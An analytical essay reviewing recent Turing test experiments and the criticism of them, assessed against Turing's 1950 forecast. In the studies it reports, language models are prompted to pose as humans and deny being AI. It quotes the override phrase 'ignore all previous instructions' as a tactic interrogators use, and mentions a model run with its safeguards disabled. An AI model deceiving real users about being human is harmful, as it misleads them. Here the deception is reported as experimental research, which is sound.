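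At 16 bits, LLaMa's storage exceeds Turing's figure by about the same factor as his figure exceeded the storage of the Manchester computer of 1950. Even so, both totals lie within the range he cited for the brain. He may have been wrong to think that the game needed so little of that capacity. LLaMa succeeded with thousands of times more storage than he expected, but this doesn't prove him wrong, because a smaller program might also succeed.

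The same comparison is impossible for GPT-4.5 because OpenAI has not published its size. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet", but the company declined to give details, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). ELIZA's short list of rules would fit easily in 125 megabytes, but ELIZA did not quite reach the 70 per cent threshold in any of the three experiments.

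## Objections and rival experiments

Most critics of the San Diego studies dispute that a model has passed Turing's test, or that passing would show thought. Few of their arguments are relevant to Turing's 1950 prediction.

### Games without a time limit

The most direct challenge comes from Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues in New Zealand. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), they argue that nobody had followed Turing's instructions, because every experimenter had imposed a time limit and used a benchmark that Turing did not specify. The team, which includes Proudfoot, adopted Copeland's scoring rule, which compares the machine's results with those of the man-and-woman game. In a revision of August 2026, they also respond to Jones and Bergen's 15-minute experiment.

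The team ran 37 machine games and 37 man-and-woman games at the University of Canterbury, with 185 people who each took part once. The interrogator sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each witness, and had no time limit for questions. The researchers kept computer science and philosophy students out of the machine game because Turing had said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, in 36 of the 37 machine games, or 97 per cent. They were right in 16 of the 37 man-and-woman games, or 43 per cent.

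The 43 per cent figure is valuable in itself because it gives a numerical value for the man-and-woman standard, which GPT-4-Turbo missed by a wide margin. The figure's 95 per cent interval runs from 28 to 59 per cent, so this standard may be about as strict as the chance standard that Jones and Bergen used.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other experimenters found that machines passed. Their interrogators took 14 minutes on average in the machine game and 24 in the man-and-woman game, and only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. But they found that a game's length had no significant effect on accuracy. In Jones and Bergen's longer games, which lasted slightly more than the average Canterbury game against the machine, interrogators identified GPT-5 only 41 per cent of the time. Time alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 41 and 97 per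 cent.

The model and its instructions are a more likely cause of the high detection rate. The Canterbury team looked for models that would deny being a bot and claim a gender, checked that they could maintain the pretence for ten questions, and chose GPT-4-Turbo over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. The prompt made it a student at the university who answered "in formal language", in one or two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen instead chose their models and prompt by trying them on real interrogators. When they gave GPT-4o no persona, interrogators identified it as a machine 78 per cent of the time, so a high detection rate for a related model with an untested prompt is not surprising.

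Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models because progress has become incremental. That is hard to accept when changing only the prompt moved GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points. A better check would be an untimed game against a recent model with the San Diego persona.

Critics correctly note that Turing set no time limit for the test itself. They add that a witness can use up a fixed limit by writing long replies, leaving less time for questions, although Jones and Bergen reduced this risk by capping messages at 300 characters. These are good reasons to doubt that any model has passed the test as Turing described it, but they do not affect his forecast, which specifies five minutes.

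The machine also did badly in a smaller experiment by Restrepo Echavarría, published in 2025. Interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. They said they recognized it because its answers were more intelligent than the human's. Temtsin and colleagues object that Restrepo Echavarría does not report whether the interrogators questioned both witnesses at once or explain the choice of seven minutes, and that ten games are too few.

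Interrogators who were guessing would get nine or more right about 1 per cent of the time, so these interrogators were probably better than chance. But interrogators with a true accuracy of 70 per cent would do as well in about 15 per cent of such experiments. The result is therefore evidence against a pass by the chance standard, but it provides little evidence about Turing's forecast.

Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes Restrepo Echavarría's conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test and the claim that nobody had yet reported a minimally serious test of the model. Giunti is right on the second point, at least if two-party tests count, because Jones and Bergen had already published theirs. Jones and Bergen cite the Canterbury and ten-game experiments as evidence that interrogators correctly identify older models more than 90 per cent of the time in three-party games.

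### Credit for the persona prompt

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa lost most of their games without the persona prompt, so a critic could credit their success to the people who wrote it. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, including ELIZA, whose rules a person wrote by hand. A language model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to adopt the persona without a written prompt, and Jones and Bergen see no important difference between the two methods.

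If a pass is supposed to be evidence of thought, it matters that the models had difficulty working out for themselves how to seem human, because the researchers did some of the thinking for them. This difficulty doesn't affect Turing's forecast, which was about what would be possible, so one successful prompt is enough. Turing also expected the machine to use tricks.

Critics including Temtsin and colleagues compare the two-party persona with Eugene Goostman because both characters had an excuse for failing hard questions. The three-party persona could similarly give short answers without raising suspicion.

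Jones and Bergen answer that superficial tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if interrogators mostly judge by style, a model with the right style can beat real people without being good at much else.

### How the interrogators questioned the witnesses

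Interrogators in the five-minute games relied heavily on style and manner. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking about a witness's day or job, and explored opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They asked whether the witness was human in 19 per cent. They tested awareness of the surroundings, such as the weather or the game's interface, in 13 per cent, and knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. These percentages add up to more than 100 because one game could involve several approaches.

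The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). Few interrogators did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love, so they can easily write about them. Jones and Bergen warn that the unusual approaches may not have caused the higher accuracy, since more skilful interrogators may have been the ones who tried them.

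Undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific workers, who asked more about emotions and taboo subjects. The students were more accurate with all but one approach, so their choice of questions does not fully explain why they did better.

When interrogators explained their verdicts, 27 per cent of their reasons concerned the witness's language and 23 per cent the flow of the conversation. Many of the reasons were gut feelings. Interrogators were most often right when they cited how directly a witness handled questions or what the witness didn't know. One correctly judged a witness to be human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

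People who knew more about language models did better in Jones and Bergen's 2023 public game, but such knowledge gave no consistent advantage in the three-party tests. In the 15-minute experiment, no measured background characteristic predicted accuracy. All these comparisons relied on participants' own reports of their knowledge. The researchers did not recruit experts, pay for correct verdicts or let interrogators practise with feedback, and they list all three as future work.

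In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport distinguishes a credulous judge, who has a friendly conversation and takes the answers at face value, from an incredulous one, typically an AI expert who probes for weaknesses. Language models have convinced credulous judges but have mostly failed with incredulous ones. Because the choice of judge matters so much, Rapaport would ask whether a system consistently passes many Turing tests with many judges.

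A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor uses a much stricter test. Kurzweil expects a machine to pass it by 2029, and Kapor does not. Under their rules, three judges each interview one machine and three people, spending two hours with each. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges' rankings have to place it at least level with two of the three people. Jones and Bergen's longest games gave an interrogator 15 minutes for both witnesses together, so they cannot settle the bet.

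Turing's prediction was about an average interrogator, so the weakness of the judges does not affect it. Their weakness is a serious problem, however, if "passed the Turing test" is taken to mean that a machine withstood determined questioning.

### Transcripts, live games and expert judges

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) provides some evidence on how experts would do. The researchers collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, three involving language (conversation, word association and image captions) and three involving vision. In more than 72,000 trials, 1,916 human judges and ten automatic ones tried to tell which responses came from machines.

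For the conversation task in the team's 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the researchers collected 510 conversations of 24 messages each, between two people, two machines or one of each. The judges read the conversations without taking part. They recognised people as human 66 per cent of the time and machines as machines 47 per cent of the time, an average accuracy of about 57 per cent. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were almost exactly as accurate against GPT-4 in 2024.

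The result was very different when judges could ask their own questions. In a live game with one human and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a version of the model that had passed half of its two-party games in San Diego, they were right every time. Its replies sometimes identified it as an AI when a question touched on politics or violence, and their length and timing also differed from those of people typing on phones. Zhang and colleagues then switched to LLaMA-3-70B, a smaller relative of the San Diego LLaMa, with its safeguards disabled. In 188 further trials with 28 people, the judges were no longer always right.

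Their ability to detect this model grew with the number of exchanges, which supports the Canterbury team's doubts about short games. Jones and Bergen found no such effect within their 15-minute games, so the value of extra time probably depends on the model and on how interrogators use that time.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine responses more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising human ones. Experts might therefore have caught GPT-4.5 more often than the students and paid workers in the San Diego studies did. Zhang's judges read fixed responses, and the experts' advantage might be larger if they could ask questions. Training with feedback improved ordinary judges only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

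### A machine more convincing than people

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person so often that the two were not strictly indistinguishable. Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that the test does not measure humanlikeness directly. Interrogators pick the witness who seems more like their idea of how people write, or less like their idea of how AI writes, and a machine can do this better than a real person. Rudeness helped ELIZA in the same way, by making it seem less like an AI.

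Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Meta. Judges called it human 67 per cent of the time when it talked with another machine, and called the speakers in conversations between two people human 64 per cent of the time. Yet a simple trained classifier detected BlenderBot more easily than any other model in the conversation task, so it differed from people in measurable ways that the human judges were not looking for.

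Rapaport makes the same point with television cooking contests. The judges compare the dishes in front of them by their own tastes, and the loser is not necessarily a bad cook.

This explanation is persuasive, but if the test measures fit with people's expectations, a win rate can change when the expectations do, even if the machine stays the same. Jones and Bergen accept this and expect people to get better at noticing how they differ from machines. A pass in 2025 therefore describes how a model fared against the interrogators of 2025. Jones and Bergen also go too far in saying that a machine with a 50 per cent win rate in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a human, because that average could come from some interrogators being reliably right and others reliably wrong.

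### Humanlikeness and thought

Philosophers were arguing about what a pass would prove long before any machine came close. Ned Block held that a machine could pass without thinking, by looking up its answers in a vast table. His argument shows that good conversation does not logically guarantee thought, although language models do not work that way. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a more practical argument in *Science* in 2024, comparing conversation to chess. People once took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, until programs played it superbly and could do nothing else. Mitchell argued that fluent conversation is not conclusive proof of general intelligence either.

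Jones and Bergen interpret the test as a measure of humanlikeness, with intelligence as only one ingredient, and they do not claim that their results show thought. In 1950 intelligence looked like the main obstacle for a machine, so Turing's sample questions were about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Computers have since become so good at these things that interrogators now treat ignorance as a sign of being human. A model may have to hide what it knows to win, and Restrepo Echavarría's interrogators caught ChatGPT-4 because it did not. The test is a poor measure of intelligence because it can penalise a machine for answering too well.

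Zhang and colleagues found further evidence that imitating humans well is different from performing a task well. Among the models that wrote image captions, GIT scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing as human.

Some researchers would stop measuring AI against people altogether. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a University of Cambridge announcement, Umang Bhatt and co-authors argued in *Science* in August 2026 that the test still shapes discussions of artificial general intelligence, years after researchers largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark.

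Rapaport is more sympathetic to Turing. He argues that Turing wanted to replace the question of whether a machine is really intelligent with the question of whether people would take it to be. On this view, the machine's inner workings don't matter to the verdict, just as nobody inspects a person's neurons before calling them intelligent. This is a fair reading of Turing, who called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". On this reading, a pass is evidence about the judges as well as the machine. Rapaport adds that passing has no bearing on whether people should trust a language model's answers.

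Rapaport also considers Turing's other forecast, that the use of words and educated opinion would change enough for people to speak freely of machines thinking. He thinks the use of words has changed, since ordinary people now talk to language models every day and ask them for advice, but he says educated opinion has not changed yet.
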